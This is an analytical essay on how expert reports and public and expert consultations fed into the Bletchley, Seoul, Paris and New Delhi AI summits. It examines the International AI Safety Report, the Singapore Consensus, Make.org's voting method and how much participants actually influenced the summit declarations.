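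The secretariat, which the UK's AI Safety Institute hosts, is another possible source of influence. Under the rules, it advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers. Governments were more careful about this when they set up the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, they wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics and stay out of the report's content. The United Nations lists Bengio as a co-chair of that panel as well. He may be the best person for both jobs, but two official accounts of the science will be less independent of each other if the same person leads them.

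By a simple count, the number of civil society organisations reviewing the report rose from 19 for the January 2025 edition to 30 for the 2026 edition. Most are think tanks, research institutes or professional academies. The 2026 list even includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. Neither list includes a trade union, so the report has not done much for the groups that complained about Bletchley.

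Ireland used its right to dissent in the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), to object to the report's tone and to what it left out about human rights and effects on society. The report's scope has since moved further from these concerns. The first full edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the second drops all four to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his 2026 foreword, Bengio attributes the change to "extensive consultation", though he doesn't say with whom. He argues that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel can cover other matters.

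That is a sensible division of labour, though it means that the scientific report most closely tied to the summits no longer covers several subjects that participants had raised before Bletchley. It still covers jobs and risks to human autonomy. Its treatment of remedies has also become less narrowly technical. The chapter called "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025 is now called "Risk management" and has a section on how society can prepare for failures.

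### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

British businesses had another meeting with the minister before the Seoul summit, which the UK co-hosted with South Korea. On 14 May 2024, a week before the summit, Michelle Donelan spoke to more than 50 senior company representatives. According to techUK (2024), she wanted their conversations to shape the government's approach, but she also told them that the summit would cover safety, innovation and inclusion. With a week left, there was perhaps time for only minor changes. The companies asked the government to showcase good practice and to look beyond the safety of advanced models to other issues, such as whether countries would recognise one another's standards.

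This event would not have reassured anyone who suspected corporate influence after Bletchley, because the audience came from business and the best-known result of Seoul was a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. But those promises needed the companies' consent, and three of the four panellists who joined Donelan came from outside industry: the heads of the British Academy and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute. Margetts was also a senior adviser to the interim edition of the scientific report.

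The hosts welcomed the interim edition. Donelan called it a landmark in her foreword, and Lee Jong-Ho, the South Korean science minister, hoped the experts would go on to find ways of reducing risk that suited both developed and developing countries. Praising the report commits ministers to very little because it makes no recommendations.

The Paris summit was a harder test of the report's influence. The French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, and her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, said in a joint foreword that the report "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the summit and that "safety brings trust!" The report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit opened.

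Leaders then published a 799-word statement. The text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025) lists science as the first of its three main principles, but a columnist complained in Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* that you had to squint to find anything about safety. The columnist described the statement as mostly about economic opportunity, with only hazy goals such as making AI "trustworthy". Knott wrote in his slides that the report was supposed to inform the discussion in Paris, adding, "As we saw, that didn't happen!" He was judging by the outcome, which gave him good reason to say so, though some officials may have read the report closely without it affecting the statement.

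CSIS reported that many civil society organisations had been enthusiastic after the British summit at Bletchley and were extremely disappointed by the French declaration. On the whole, these can't have been the groups that signed the open letter to Sunak. They wanted more attention to frontier risks, and the Paris summit paid less, just after scientists had given governments their fullest account of those risks so far.

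The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the New Delhi summit would "showcase" the report's second edition. His Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to link safety to India's priorities of inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Because the report made no recommendations, he could endorse it and still promote his own agenda. The United States had a Commerce Department official on the panel for both earlier versions but is not among the countries the 2026 edition names. Its absence is a serious loss for a report about frontier AI, since many of the leading developers are American.

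All three editions appeared shortly before the summit they were meant to inform, when the host had already chosen the themes and officials had probably drafted most of the declaration. The panel's members could in principle get round this problem, because they see drafts earlier. They are also supposed to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the members' page of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. How well this works must depend on each member's access to the officials who are negotiating. A nominee from a ministry can easily talk to them, but Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who presumably had less direct access.

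A deeper reason governments can ignore the report is that none of them had to approve it. Mila, Bengio's institute, said in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had inspired the project. But governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. This is slow and leads to haggling, which Bengio's writers avoided, but it also makes it awkward for governments to reject the findings afterwards.

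The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise for the UN panel to get political buy-in. An advisory council could amend the report's wording, with a two-thirds majority for each change, and would then approve the final version, by consensus if possible. This might work, but the same majority could also remove a finding that was correct and inconvenient. Bengio's arrangement is probably better for a report meant to inform governments about the evidence, even if it meant the report was ignored in Paris.

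### The San Francisco conference

Some expert meetings had a narrower purpose. The UK's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024 to help sixteen companies write the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul to publish before the Paris summit. In these documents a developer says which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would detect them and what it would do about them. The companies had also agreed to stop developing or deploying a model if they couldn't reduce its risks sufficiently (UK government, *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, 2024).

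AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) describes an invitation-only "Road to France" event for about 100 people. The institute asked those invited to submit papers beforehand, and companies could bring drafts of their frameworks for criticism. The organisers asked precise questions, such as who should set the threshold for an intolerable risk, whether it should depend only on what a model can do, and how much it would cost to protect a model from theft. They also asked what opportunities outsiders had to contribute to the frameworks. They planned to publish most of the submissions.

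The day after the announcement, a member of the public sent a freedom of information request asking how the organisers had chosen the guests. In its first *Response* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024), the department said that the conference was mainly for employees of the companies that had signed at Seoul, with specialist researchers as a secondary audience. After the applicant replied that this described the audience but gave no selection criteria, the department said that it had looked for a record of high-quality work on the topics, preferably hands-on, and listed more than 40 organisations.

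The list was better than critics might have expected. It included the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which had both signed the open letter before Bletchley, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has experience with intolerable risks. People invited from outside the companies normally had to pay their own way, though the department would consider helping individual researchers who couldn't afford to come. Company employees were not eligible for help.

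The conference aimed to improve safety frameworks that companies would write and publish themselves, so its success did not depend on the Paris declaration. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The companies had already promised to do this at Seoul, so the number is little evidence of what the conference added. But the frameworks are public, so outsiders can check them, including those of any company that ignored good advice in San Francisco. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, mentions a tracker that civil society groups released after the February deadline, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks.

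### The Singapore meetings

On 26 April 2025, two and a half months after the Paris summit, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from universities, governments, safety organisations, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also took part, so Chinese and American scientists discussed the same draft.

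*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft by a planning committee of eight, who based it on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from bodies such as the UK's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic. All participants received the draft, and the committee revised it several times in response to their comments. The final version sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that competitors might gain by sharing, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information.

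The press gave this agreement a lot of attention, and Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, contrasted it with the split among governments in February. But the scientists had an easier task than the governments. The organisers had invited them, they spoke for themselves rather than their employers, and the document left out research on AI policy. It is much easier to agree that better tests for dangerous capabilities would be useful than on what a government should do when a model fails one.

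The Singapore Consensus does not provide much independent confirmation of the priorities in the International AI Safety Report, because some of the same people wrote both documents. Bengio sat on the planning committee for the Consensus, and three of the other seven members (Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang) had been senior advisers to the report.

The Singapore Conference on AI had no direct link to an AI summit. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025), Singapore's digital minister hoped that it would feed into a roundtable of digital ministers a month later. Speaking a week before a general election, she said that voters can choose their government but will be on the receiving end of AI "without much say over who shapes its trajectory". The conference gave experts some say. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, which calls the consensus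 a "living document", officials from Singapore's media and technology regulator later invited comments from everyone else.

A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition of the Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse as a fourth area of research, because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough. A new companion report drew on leading developers' practices to address the risks of AI agents, which can act without step-by-step human direction.

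The new edition of the consensus has a guide for policymakers, although the contributors insist that it is "not a policy document". On child sexual abuse material, they describe the science as comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They add that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Experts at a workshop on research priorities can tell governments that these incentives are needed, but they can't create them.

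## What did France ask the public and experts, and how much reached the Paris summit?

Before the Paris summit, members of the public could propose policies and vote on them, whereas before Bletchley they could ask the organisers questions in two sessions on social media. Between September and December 2024, five organisations ran two consultations in partnership with the French government, one online for anybody and one for experts. They were Make.org, a French company that runs mass online consultations; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; the French Digital Council (CNNum), which advises the government; and two groups at elite Paris universities, the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure (ENS) and a technology policy hub at Sciences Po. The insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent and the American non-profit Fathom supported the public consultation.

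Some of the organisers had ties to the host government. CNNum is an official advisory body. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy in charge of the summit, also chaired the board of the ENS, according to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. These ties probably helped the results reach her, but they may also have made the organisers less inclined to question the summit's agenda.

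### What was still open

France had settled on five themes for the summit before it opened the public consultation in mid-September 2024. The record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, lists them as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Macron had put Bouverot in charge of preparing the summit in March, and five "contact groups", one for each theme, had been working since the summer, as AFNU reports.

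This was less restrictive than the British approach, because a theme as broad as trust in AI rules out almost nothing. The groups still had to decide what to do under each theme, such as which initiatives to launch and who would pay for them. The organisers' own *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports that the five working groups included more than 700 people, and calls the preparation unprecedented in its inclusiveness.

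Make.org promised to pass the public's answers to those groups and published its report on 21 November. On 9 December the five organisers presented both sets of results at the OECD's headquarters in Paris to more than 100 leaders from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The summit opened nine weeks later, which was enough time to adjust an initiative already in preparation but probably not to find money and partners for a new one. Bouverot thanked the participants and said she was glad they were calling for action, since action was the summit's aim, but this remark would have suited almost any set of results.

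### From votes to "popular ideas"

Make.org asked the public one question: "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" People answered with proposals, usually one sentence long, and voted for, against or neutral on other people's proposals. They could also tag a proposal as a favourite, realistic, obvious or nonsense.

According to Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 people took part and cast 121,325 votes. They submitted 575 proposals, of which the organisers validated 502. Make.org's results page gives the same figures for participants and votes but counts 649 proposals, and Make.org doesn't explain the difference of 74. The page also gives the opening date as 18 September, two days later than the report does.

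Even on the higher count, at most about one participant in 18 wrote a proposal. The average participant voted about ten times, on a small fraction of the proposals, and the average proposal received about 240 votes. Make.org sorted the proposals by those votes.

| Zone | Rule |
|---|---|
| Consensus | More than 60% of votes in favour |
| Controversy | Fewer than 60% in favour and more than 15% against |
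| Rejected | More than 60% against |
| Low-frequency | More than 40% neutral |

These rules overlap. A proposal with 25% in favour and 65% against fits both the controversy and rejection zones, so Make.org presumably checked for rejection first. Other proposals fit none of the zones, such as one with 58% in favour, 10% against and 32% neutral.

Make.org next removed borderline cases. To stay in the consensus zone, a proposal now needed more than 63% in favour. To stay in the controversy zone, it needed less than 55% in favour and more than 20% against. Analysts then grouped similar proposals into 15 "popular" ideas and 9 "controversial" ones. By a simple count, the 24 groups contain 360 proposals.

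A participant called Maryline proposed that people stop using AI because of the perverse uses already visible. Make.org's results page shows that 49% of voters agreed and 39% disagreed, leaving 12% neutral. Support was too low for the consensus zone, and too few voters were neutral for the last zone. The 39% against exceeded the 15% needed for controversy but fell short of the 60% needed for rejection. The proposal also passed the second filter, which requires less than 55% in favour and more than 20% against. It appears among the nine controversial ideas as "Stop the use of AI".

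More voters agreed with Maryline's proposal than disagreed, by ten points. It was still labelled controversial, as was a proposal to introduce AI management tools in hospitals to save money, which voters opposed by 59% to 28%. A working group that saw only the list of controversial ideas couldn't tell that voters had favoured one and opposed the other.

The thresholds are also finer than the data can support. If 240 votes were a random sample of the public, a result of 60% could easily be off by six points in either direction, twice the margin Make.org added above the consensus line.

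### Who voted

Participants selected themselves, so the votes were not a random sample. Make.org's results page compares each age group's share of the votes, not of the participants, with its share of the population. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and make up 29%. The population figures come from the French statistics office, so the comparison can't show how well the votes represented anyone outside France.

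A difference of this size can determine whether a proposal near the threshold enters the consensus zone. Suppose 70% of people aged 55 and over support a proposal, along with 50% of younger people. Given the ages of those who voted, overall support would be about 61%, enough to enter the zone. If voters' ages had matched those of the French population, support would be about 58%, which is too low. But age alone could not have produced the 86% support for the most popular idea.

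Make.org could have corrected for age by giving younger people's votes more weight, but this would not have corrected for interest in the subject. A 30-year-old woman who votes on AI policy may be a programmer or an illustrator who has lost commissions, and she probably cares more about AI than her neighbours who didn't vote. Counting her vote one and a half times would balance the age groups but add no information about her neighbours' views. To avoid this problem, a coalition launched at the summit plans to recruit 10,000 people who match their countries' populations, according to Democracy Without Borders.

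The site also showed little about who was behind a proposal. One of the most controversial proposals, on training people to use AI at work, was opposed by 38% of voters. It came from an account called "Axa", which may have belonged to the sponsor or to somebody with a similar name.

The consultation can therefore show which ideas came from people interested enough to take part, and which of those ideas other participants liked. That is useful to a working group that needs ideas, but it is a poor basis for telling ministers what "citizens" want. The organisers nonetheless tended to present it that way.

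### What the public wanted

The most popular answers were about restraining AI, although the question asked for ideas to make it useful. Monitoring the expansion of AI and defining its role in society came first, with 86% support. Common ethics and governance for the whole world got 85%, protecting democracy 84%, and stronger laws 81%. On the first of these, according to Make.org's report, people wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent a possible loss of control. One wrote that we should "control AI before it controls us". So the French organisers heard concerns about AI safety in the Bletchley sense from the public as well as from scientists.

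Some participants proposed clear labels on AI-generated content, an international virtual laboratory for testing AI security, and reports on AI like those the IPCC writes on climate change. Such a report more or less existed already, since the interim edition of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report had come out four months before the consultation opened.

The largest group of proposals (56) was about using AI to simplify administrative procedures, but Make.org classed the idea as controversial. The vote on one typical proposal was tied, with 43% for and 43% against.

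Voters also distinguished between uses of AI within the same field. They supported using it for medical diagnosis but not for cutting hospital costs. They wanted people to be taught about its risks and biases, but were divided over using it to teach and over requiring teachers to train in it. These distinctions would have been more useful to the working groups than the general enthusiasm for global governance, because no government came to Paris planning to oppose ethical principles.

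Make.org's report also includes essays on each theme, which the participants did not write. One mentions GPT-5 as if it already existed, nine months before OpenAI released it. Others repeat proposals from the French government's AI Commission, which Bouverot had co-chaired, such as a World AI Organisation and a €10 billion investment fund. Her working groups therefore received her own commission's ideas in a report on public opinion.

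### The experts' list

The Future Society led the expert consultation and reports more than 200 contributors from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. OpenMined, a non-profit that contributed advice on auditing AI, refers to more than 200 expert organisations in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit*. The difference matters because an organisation may have consulted its members before replying, whereas individuals usually speak only for themselves.

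The experts discussed how governments could carry out their proposals and who would need to cooperate. The final list had 15 deliverables in five priority areas: governance, shared standards for safe AI, education, the environment, and AI in the public interest. Several of these areas overlap with the summit's themes. The deliverables were much more specific than the public's proposals. For example, the experts wanted a public report card on whether AI companies had kept their commitments and clear thresholds at which a system would need oversight.

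The report card and the thresholds would both have followed naturally from the promises companies made at Seoul. Outsiders could publish a report card without a treaty or any company's consent. Thresholds are harder, because someone with authority has to act when a system crosses them.

### Did the summit implement 55% of it?

On 28 February 2025, seventeen days after the summit ended, The Future Society published its assessment that the summit had implemented 55% of the recommendations. Claims about pre-summit consultations are rarely this definite, and the British government never tried to calculate a similar figure for its 24 events.

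The assessors must have given partial credit or counted smaller items to reach that percentage, since eight of the 15 deliverables would make 53% and nine would make 60%. Both methods are reasonable but depend on judgment, and another assessor might have been stricter about what counts as implementation.

In April, The Future Society and a French think tank published *10 AI Governance Priorities*, a survey of 40 civil society organisations. In it, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) wrote that the summit had "partly addressed" the gaps in AI governance. They credited the summit with the Current AI foundation, observatories of AI's effects on the workforce, and a leaderboard that scores AI models on energy use. In *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, the trade association techUK also lists a coalition for sustainable AI, led by France and two UN agencies. The table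 compares some of the recommendations with the nearest results.

| Priority area | Some of the recommendations | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | International scientific cooperation on AI risks; ways for civil society and Global Majority countries to take part | The International AI Safety Report |
| Shared standards | A report card on companies' commitments; clear thresholds for oversight | No concrete, enforceable mechanism, according to Jeanmaire and colleagues |
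| Education and work | A global initiative on AI education and critical thinking; a task force on disruption to jobs | Workforce observatories |
| Environment | A "GreenAI Leaderboard"; mandatory efficiency standards | The energy leaderboard; the coalition for sustainable AI |
| Public interest | An "AI Commons" initiative; a charter for public interest AI | Current AI |

The clearest error is in the first row, where The Future Society counted the scientific report as a success even though governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, ten months before the consultation began. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* describes France as dismissing the report at its own summit. The report may also not be what the experts had asked for, because the organisers called this recommendation scientific "cooperation" in one place and an international "panel" in another. A yearly report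 clearly counts as cooperation, but a panel suggests a permanent body.

Removing the report makes little difference to the total. If all 15 deliverables counted equally and the report had received full marks, the summit would still have implemented about 52% of the other 14. The more serious problem is that governments may carry out a recommendation without having been influenced by it.

The Current AI foundation, for example, would probably have existed without the experts' advice. Public interest AI had been a summit theme since the summer, and it had its own envoy, Martin Tisné. In the summit's press kit, he warned that a small circle of private companies was concentrating progress in AI, and argued that society must stay in control. At the parliamentary hearing, the figure quoted to Bouverot for the planned foundation was €2.5 billion over five years. The French are very unlikely to have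 arranged a project of that size in nine weeks because some experts had recommended an AI commons, though the experts may have strengthened Tisné's case or improved the details.

The energy leaderboard is a more likely example of the consultation's influence. The environment had no theme of its own, and the leaderboard closely resembles the one the experts had asked for. But the experts may have recommended it because they already knew about the project. France also had its own reasons to raise the subject. The summit's declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, begins by invoking the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, which France had promoted since 2023.

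The consultation recommended mandatory standards on energy efficiency, but the summit produced a coalition to encourage dialogue and joint projects. The consultation also recommended a task force on jobs, but the summit produced observatories, which can measure a problem without acting on it. Jeanmaire and colleagues thought that major AI risks would probably persist without concrete and enforceable mechanisms. The public had also voted most heavily for oversight and stronger laws, so the summit did least about some of the most popular ideas. This was partly beyond the host's control, since a summit can't pass laws and two important governments wouldn't sign even a non-binding text.

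The Future Society also had an interest in the result. It had run half of the consultation and helped to write the recommendations, and governments are more likely to invite an organisation back if its last exercise seems to have worked. But it also wanted governments to do more, which gave it a reason to be critical, and a score of 55% means the summit fell well short of the recommendations. The figure is a fair rough measure of how far the summit's results matched the recommendations, but it almost certainly overstates the consultation's influence.

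### Other ways in

According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*, the summit, which India co-chaired, would draw on the expertise of a steering committee as well as the consultations. The organisers said they had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, among others, but this combined figure doesn't show how many were companies.

The preparation also included small events. On 3 October 2024, Renaissance Numérique (2024), the think tank that later worked with The Future Society on the survey, held a round table with three speakers on the citizen's place in AI governance. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official assembly of unions, employers and associations, drafted an opinion on AI in the public interest. CESE's *La contribution de la société civile au Sommet pour l'action* presents this opinion as civil society's contribution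 to the summit.

Unions thus had more opportunities to give their views than they'd had in Britain, but they were still unhappy. The CGT, one of France's main union confederations, was asked for a written contribution. In it, the CGT strongly regretted that the organisers had not formally involved French, European or international unions in preparing the summit, except through an existing committee for social dialogue (CGT, 2025). It objected most to unions' absence from planning the "future of work" theme.

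The CGT's complaint was narrower than the one British unions had made before Bletchley. The CGT had been consulted but wanted to help plan the sessions on work, and it is hard to see why a host that sets aside a fifth of its agenda for work would refuse. The French could argue that unions had already given their views through the expert consultation and the council, but that would not address the CGT's request to help with planning.

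The French Labour Ministry held an international conference on AI and work on 10 February, the first day of the summit. It streamed the conference on YouTube, but the summit's main sessions took place elsewhere in Paris that day. The ministry's programme, *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), opens with the director of AI at Schneider Electric, a large engineering company.

One outside organisation, Partnership on AI, claims a more direct effect. It is a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. In *The AI Action Summit*, it says that its guidelines informed a pledge companies made at the summit on trustworthy AI at work, which covered training, workers' privacy and the rights of people who label data for AI systems. Partnership on AI is reporting its own success, so the claim needs some caution. It is still plausible, because people drafting a pledge can copy from a finished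 guideline on data labelling more easily than they can use the finding that 81% of voters favour stronger laws.

### Getting into the room

The summit's events ran from 6 to 11 February. Almost 1,000 people from business, government and civil society came to the Grand Palais exhibition hall on the first of the two main days, according to the *AI Action Summit report* from AI for Good, the UN's AI platform. World leaders met there on the second day, while companies had a Business Day at Station F, a start-up campus.

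Some of the surrounding events were also restricted. The OECD listed a session on the evening of 10 February, about a challenge to combat misinformation, that people could register for. It also listed an afternoon on the future of AI governance at its headquarters the next day, which was by invitation only. The leaders were meeting that same day, so even invited guests could have had little effect on the declaration.

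New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports that Macron and Bouverot opened the summit by stressing inclusivity and consensus. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that attended the main summit, complained in *AI Action Summit* that the French had invited only a few civil society organisations, especially from the Global Majority. It thought the hosts had given technology companies the platform and left little room for others to take part meaningfully.

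Komaitis (2025), in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities*, compared hosting an AI summit to hosting the Olympics, since both raise the host country's profile. He wanted governments to redesign how they involve outsiders so that everyone taking part would support the results. That seems too much to expect when participants disagree about whether AI needs more or less regulation. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* makes the more modest criticism that at every summit so far, the governments' decision track has remained disconnected from civil society and academic input.

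Attendees who spoke to the press were somewhat less critical. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found general agreement that Paris had made more room for competing visions of AI, with no guarantee that these would prevail. This is compatible with Access Now's complaint, because a host can broaden the agenda and still give most of the platform to companies. The five themes had already broadened the agenda before the consultations opened.

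Macron later held a much smaller meeting on AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that he gathered about 50 participants in November 2026, including executives from seven AI companies and some civil society representatives, to agree on a joint declaration.

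## Did India's much larger process give participants more influence?

India's public consultation was about the same size as France's, although India has about twenty times as many people. MyGov, the Indian government's participation website, received 645 submissions, while Make.org's results page for the French consultation shows 649 proposals. The rest of India's process was much bigger than anything earlier hosts had tried. The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on 'Democratizing AI'* reproduces a briefing in which the IT ministry counted consultations with more than 500 organisations and about 300 pre-summit events. Over 100 countries also engaged through the government's seven working groups, which it called chakras, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

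Outsiders could only affect the choice of themes before 25 September 2025, when the government announced them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6–30 June 2025 | MyGov consultation |
| 7 and 14 June | Stakeholder consultations, the first of them for start-ups |
| 25 June | Closed session at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway |
| August | The organisers invite applications to run sessions before and during the summit |
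| 25 September | The government announces the seven themes |
| October to December | Many of the pre-summit events, in India and abroad |
| January 2026 | Working groups meet in Lucknow and Chennai |
| 16–18 February | Open days of the summit; the working groups present their results on the 18th |
| 19 February | Leaders gather, and most attendees can't get in |

### The MyGov consultation

In MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), the ministry asked for suggestions about the summit's "themes, outcomes, priorities, and more" and promised that the answers would help shape its themes and key deliverables. The UK and France had both settled their themes before consulting the public.

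However, the invitation already contained part of the agenda. The ministry wrote of a summit that would advance "inclusive growth, social development, and a healthier planet". By September the summit had three official principles, or sutras, called People, Planet and Progress, so the government presumably had something like them in mind when it invited comments. But the invitation did not list the seven narrower themes. Officials had almost three months to use the comments before announcing those themes in Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025).

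The comments vary widely. One respondent feared that AI would put a whole generation out of work, and wanted the government to train those workers to build applications based on their knowledge of their trades. The same person posted again, so fewer than 645 people took part. Another wanted a smart board in every high school, video lessons at up to 1.5 times normal speed, and martial arts until class 10. MyGov also received a message in Hindi, typed in Roman letters, with good wishes for the country and patriotic slogans at the end. Another comment repeats a line from the ministry's invitation almost word for word. An IT manager from a city development company wrote in after missing the stakeholder meeting on 14 June.

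Much of this has little to do with anything governments could agree on at a summit, partly because the question included no draft for people to correct or options to choose between.

Anyone can read the comments on MyGov, whereas the British published nothing comparable for most of their 24 events. But the consultation page has no reply or synthesis, and the ministry doesn't seem to have published one elsewhere. Officials later told journalists that the consultations, including MyGov, had shaped the themes of the working groups. They may be right, since one theme was skills and at least one respondent had asked for retraining. But any government planning an AI summit in 2025 would probably have thought of skills anyway. Outsiders could test the officials' claim only if the ministry had published an early list of themes or explained which comments had changed it.

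People were much keener to enter the summit's competitions. Three global challenges drew around 4,700 submissions, about seven times as many as the consultation.

### Meetings and pre-summit events

Some invited groups also gave their views before the government announced the themes. According to a respondent on MyGov, the ministry held its third stakeholder consultation, for start-ups, the day after the MyGov page opened. The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, ran the closed session in Norway with a UN office. Participants from civil society, universities and industry discussed the lessons of earlier summits with the IndiaAI Mission, the government body preparing the next one.

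The ministry's figure of 500 organisations presumably covers some of these meetings. The briefing does not break the figure down into companies, universities and charities, so it has the same weakness as France's combined figure of 800.

Most of the pre-summit events seem to have come later. In *On the ground at India's AI Impact Summit*, Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, which promotes open-source technology, dates the start of planning to August, when the organisers announced how to apply to run sessions. The ministry wanted the pre-summit events to "bring in diverse perspectives and build momentum". They could build momentum even if nobody recorded those perspectives, and the ministry's briefing didn't explain how officials would collect what people said at 300 events. It counted 57 events across more than 25 countries, which suggests that about four fifths of the 300 took place in India.

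The best-documented series came from the Centre for Communication Governance and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and non-profits concerned with rights online. The Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* lists seven events, four of them accredited by the Indian government. Only the session in Norway took place before the themes were announced. The other six, in Buenos Aires, Cape Town, New Delhi, Barcelona (twice) and Geneva, could still influence what the working groups did under each theme.

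Some organisers had more direct access to officials. Carnegie India, a think tank, ran a two-day event in December with the Ministry of External Affairs, which later published the summit's declaration. According to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, more than 200 people took part in the closed sessions and over 1,200 attended the public ones, online or in person. Those in the closed sessions probably had a better chance of influencing the negotiations.

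### The working groups

Each working group prepared one theme over several months. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* (2026) describes the members as governments, international organisations and experts. Foreign governments shared the leadership, which gave them a role in the preparations that they would not otherwise have had. For instance, Rwanda co-chaired the group on human capital, and Japan co-chaired the one on safe and trusted AI.

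The groups also served India's own purposes. Elets eGov's *IndiaAI convenes hybrid working group meeting on AI for economic growth* (2026) reports that the Lucknow meeting was meant both to get countries and experts to contribute to the group's deliverables and to showcase Indian uses of AI that others could copy. The meeting brought in Indian start-ups, research institutions, industry bodies and public agencies, a list with no obvious place for a union or a rights group.

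Civil society did have some access to the group on safe and trusted AI. CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, the programme of an event at a research centre in Chennai, lists the director of the Centre for Communication Governance on a public panel about India's AI governance guidelines, along with people from Microsoft and Anthropic, though the organisers had yet to confirm the panellists. They could not also have attended a closed roundtable for about 20 people on an "AI Safety Commons", which was scheduled for the same time. The roundtable's topic mattered more for the summit, because the governments later endorsed a Trusted AI Commons, which appears to be the same project under another name.

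Experts also advised through Expert Engagement Groups, which the organisers set up as part of the summit. The Global Network Initiative and its Delhi partner contributed to two of them, and claim to have helped shape the voluntary commitments on multilingual AI that companies made at the summit. They may well have improved the details, but nobody needed to lobby for the subject itself in a country with as many languages as India. The ministry's June invitation to the public had already mentioned languages. Sinha (2026) also reports in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that the government itself was asking companies to make their models work better across languages.

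### What reached the declaration

On the third day of the summit, speakers presented the working groups' main results, according to Digital India's *India's vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026). Leaders met the next day. Their declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section on each of the seven themes, and each mentions at least one product.

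| Working group | Product in the declaration | What governments did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note of" it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for sharing successful uses of AI | "Take note of" it |
| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice; a guidance note | "Recognize" its development |
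| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "Take note of" it |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | "Take note of" its development |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development | "Take note of" them |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles; a playbook on AI infrastructure | "Recognize" the principles; "take note of" the playbook |

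Neither the British partner events nor the French consultations left as clear a trace in what governments endorsed. People who helped draft the reskilling principles can point to the sentence where those principles appear, but people who posted on MyGov, and most of those who attended the pre-summit events, can't point to a sentence that reflects their input.

The sign of participants' influence is also rather weak. When diplomats "take note of" a document, they acknowledge that it exists without agreeing to follow its recommendations. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in this short text.

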